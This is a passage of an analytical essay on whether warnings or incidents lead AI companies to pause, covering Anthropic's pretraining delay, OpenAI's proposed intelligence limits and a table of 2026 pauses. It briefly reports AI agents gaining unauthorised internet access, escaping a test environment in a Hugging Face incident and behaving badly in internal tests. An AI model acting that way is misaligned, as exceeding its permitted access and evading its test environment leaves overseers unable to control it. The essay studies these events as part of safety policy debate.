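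President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, contrasts his answer with the reaction in China, where the *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each side treated restraint as a benefit to the other. Amodei's proposal gave some reason for this view, because he wanted to slow frontier AI development while keeping the American lead and the controls on chip exports to China.

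In September the two governments agreed on a smaller measure, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel doesn't slow either government's progress, so both could support it while disagreeing completely about who should win.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him at length explaining that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it began. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies were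 rarely more than a few months apart.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Unless Anthropic hires replacements, these transfers may slow it for longer than the delay does.

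The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's overall speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even with no progress for six weeks of the year, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the earlier rate.

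Another of Anthropic's measures addresses recursive self-improvement more directly. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If each model took four months to help build the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by about 75%. Neither would stop the cycle, but the longer wait would give people much more time to discover what a new model does before it starts working on its successor.

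Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours with OpenAI's own proposal. They wanted limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems could exceed that of people, which could rise as safety techniques improved. To measure intelligence they suggested perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

\[
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)
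\]

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model predicted for the *i*-th token, and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2.

A limit of this kind would apply equally to tools and agents. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers a doctor's question or runs a company for five years, because the score depends on its predictions, not on what its owner lets it do. OpenAI's proposal would also require developers to show they could monitor a model before going beyond the first threshold. That might restrict agents in practice, since people have more reason to monitor a system that acts. But OpenAI did not propose to limit the breadth of an AI's goals or to keep a person in the loop.

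| Trigger | What companies did | How long | Work toward more autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No leading laboratory announced a pause | None | Continued |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | OpenAI announced plans for an automated researcher | None | Continued |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, 2026 | Anthropic limited access | About four months, by Amodei's account | Only general release waited |
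| Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra, July and August 2026 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Partly waited |
| Incidents in Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises | Partly waited |
| Unauthorised internet access, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models | 11 days | Waited |
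| GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct in internal tests, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release | A later version was out by late November | Release waited |
| Anthropic's own higher standard, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Partly waited |

These companies responded to the incidents mostly by changing when and where they trained agents and how closely they monitored them. None of them abandoned agents or permanently narrowed the agents' goals.

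### The charge that danger sells

Critics have long suspected AI companies of talking about danger to make their products sound impressive. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, then released it about nine months later. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's delay of pretraining as another example. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, and announced the delay 11 days later. Outsiders had not seen the original start date and could not check when work really began, and Anthropic would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

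Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the stock was also joining a major group of share indexes that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy it whatever they thought of the delay, so the rise can't show how much the warning was worth to the company.

Other evidence suggests the delay was more than publicity. Anthropic had already disclosed it in October among the risks in its prospectus, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in such a document. Even *Same Song, New Ticker* concluded that something had probably changed. A firm that wanted only attention could also have announced that the model was dangerous and then sold it to everyone. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding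 Mythos back from February to June.

But restricting a model can also make customers want it more, and a company may sincerely fear its product and still benefit from saying so. The effect therefore matters more here than the motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic succeeds by being responsible and its competitors copy it. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

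In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race and pulls them towards safety standards that he considers far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. He praises the promise to admit evaluators but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

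If Amodei's account of recruitment is accurate, a reputation for caution makes rivals more careful but also brings talented people to a company that builds some of the world's most capable agents. As with OpenAI's founding team, some of these people may only have changed employers. Amodei doesn't say how many would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

### People who changed course

Hinton knew about the dangers of AI long before he acted on them. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he continued his research, he said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His answer is much more direct evidence that curiosity motivates researchers than anything in Yudkowsky's or Carlsmith's reasoning about them.

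Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the latest language models changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio changed direction at about the same time and went on to develop Scientist AI. He had come across the arguments about losing control of AI some years earlier, but took them much more seriously after using ChatGPT.

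Both men changed their minds without an accident. They had heard warnings but did not act on them until they saw AI do things they had not expected so soon. People may learn from a warning why progress is dangerous, but use that explanation only once they can see the progress.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said that no laboratory knew how to align AGI. Because Adler was a safety researcher, his departure did little to slow the building of agents directly, but it may have had more effect by freeing him to speak publicly.

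Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Alberto partly credits his resignation with bringing concern about AI safety into the mainstream just before Amodei published his essay. Coxon may therefore have influenced the companies more by leaving than he could have by quietly refusing particular work.

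These four cases show that AI's dangers can change what a leading researcher does. They provide little evidence of how often that happens, because most people who join or avoid the field after a warning never announce it.

### Why the dates don't settle it

Judging only by timing, incidents appear to be much more effective than warnings at getting AI companies to stop. No leading company stopped after the open letters, but two paused some of their training within weeks of the discoveries in July 2026. However, those companies may have seen the incidents as a reason to stop partly because of the earlier warnings.

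A small calculation shows how. Suppose that managers will pause only if they think it more likely than not that their agents are dangerously hard to control. Let *p* be the probability they give this before an incident, and suppose the incident is *L* times as likely if the danger is real as it is otherwise. Afterwards their probability should be

\[
P = \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)}
\]

Managers who have ignored every warning might start with an estimate of 5%. An incident with *L* = 9 would raise it to 32%, and they would carry on. Managers whose estimate had already risen to 15% because of the warnings would end up at 61% after the same incident, and they would pause. Without the incident, they would have stayed at 15% and done nothing. An observer who looked only at the timing would give the incident all the credit, although the pause needed both the warnings and the incident.

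OpenAI's August pause fits this pattern. One of its two stated triggers was the possibility that Astra would reach the Critical threshold for danger in OpenAI's safety rules. The company had included that threshold, in effect a warning, in December 2023, nine months after the first open letter, and waited to act on it until a model might reach it.

People could also interpret the Hugging Face incident differently. Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective", while Alberto mentions the possibility of ordinary negligence across the industry. Someone who sees negligence will repair the test environment and continue, but a person who has spent years reading about AI systems that escape human control is more likely to wonder what a stronger system would have done.

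Incidents in turn make warnings more believable. Amodei based the warning in his September essay partly on an incident, and Anthropic's delay came two months later. He said no incident had caused the delay, but the company made the decision after a summer with many incidents. More capable AI also causes both incidents and warnings. Amodei gave faster progress as a separate reason for slowing down, and it might have been enough for him even if OpenAI's agents had never escaped.

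A better comparison would need similar incidents at companies that differed in how seriously they had taken the warnings. If a company whose leaders had always dismissed the danger stopped training for as long as OpenAI did, the incident alone would probably have been enough to cause the pause. If it fixed the fault and resumed the next morning, the warnings would look more important. Such a company might also be less likely to report the incident, so regulators would first have to make reporting compulsory.
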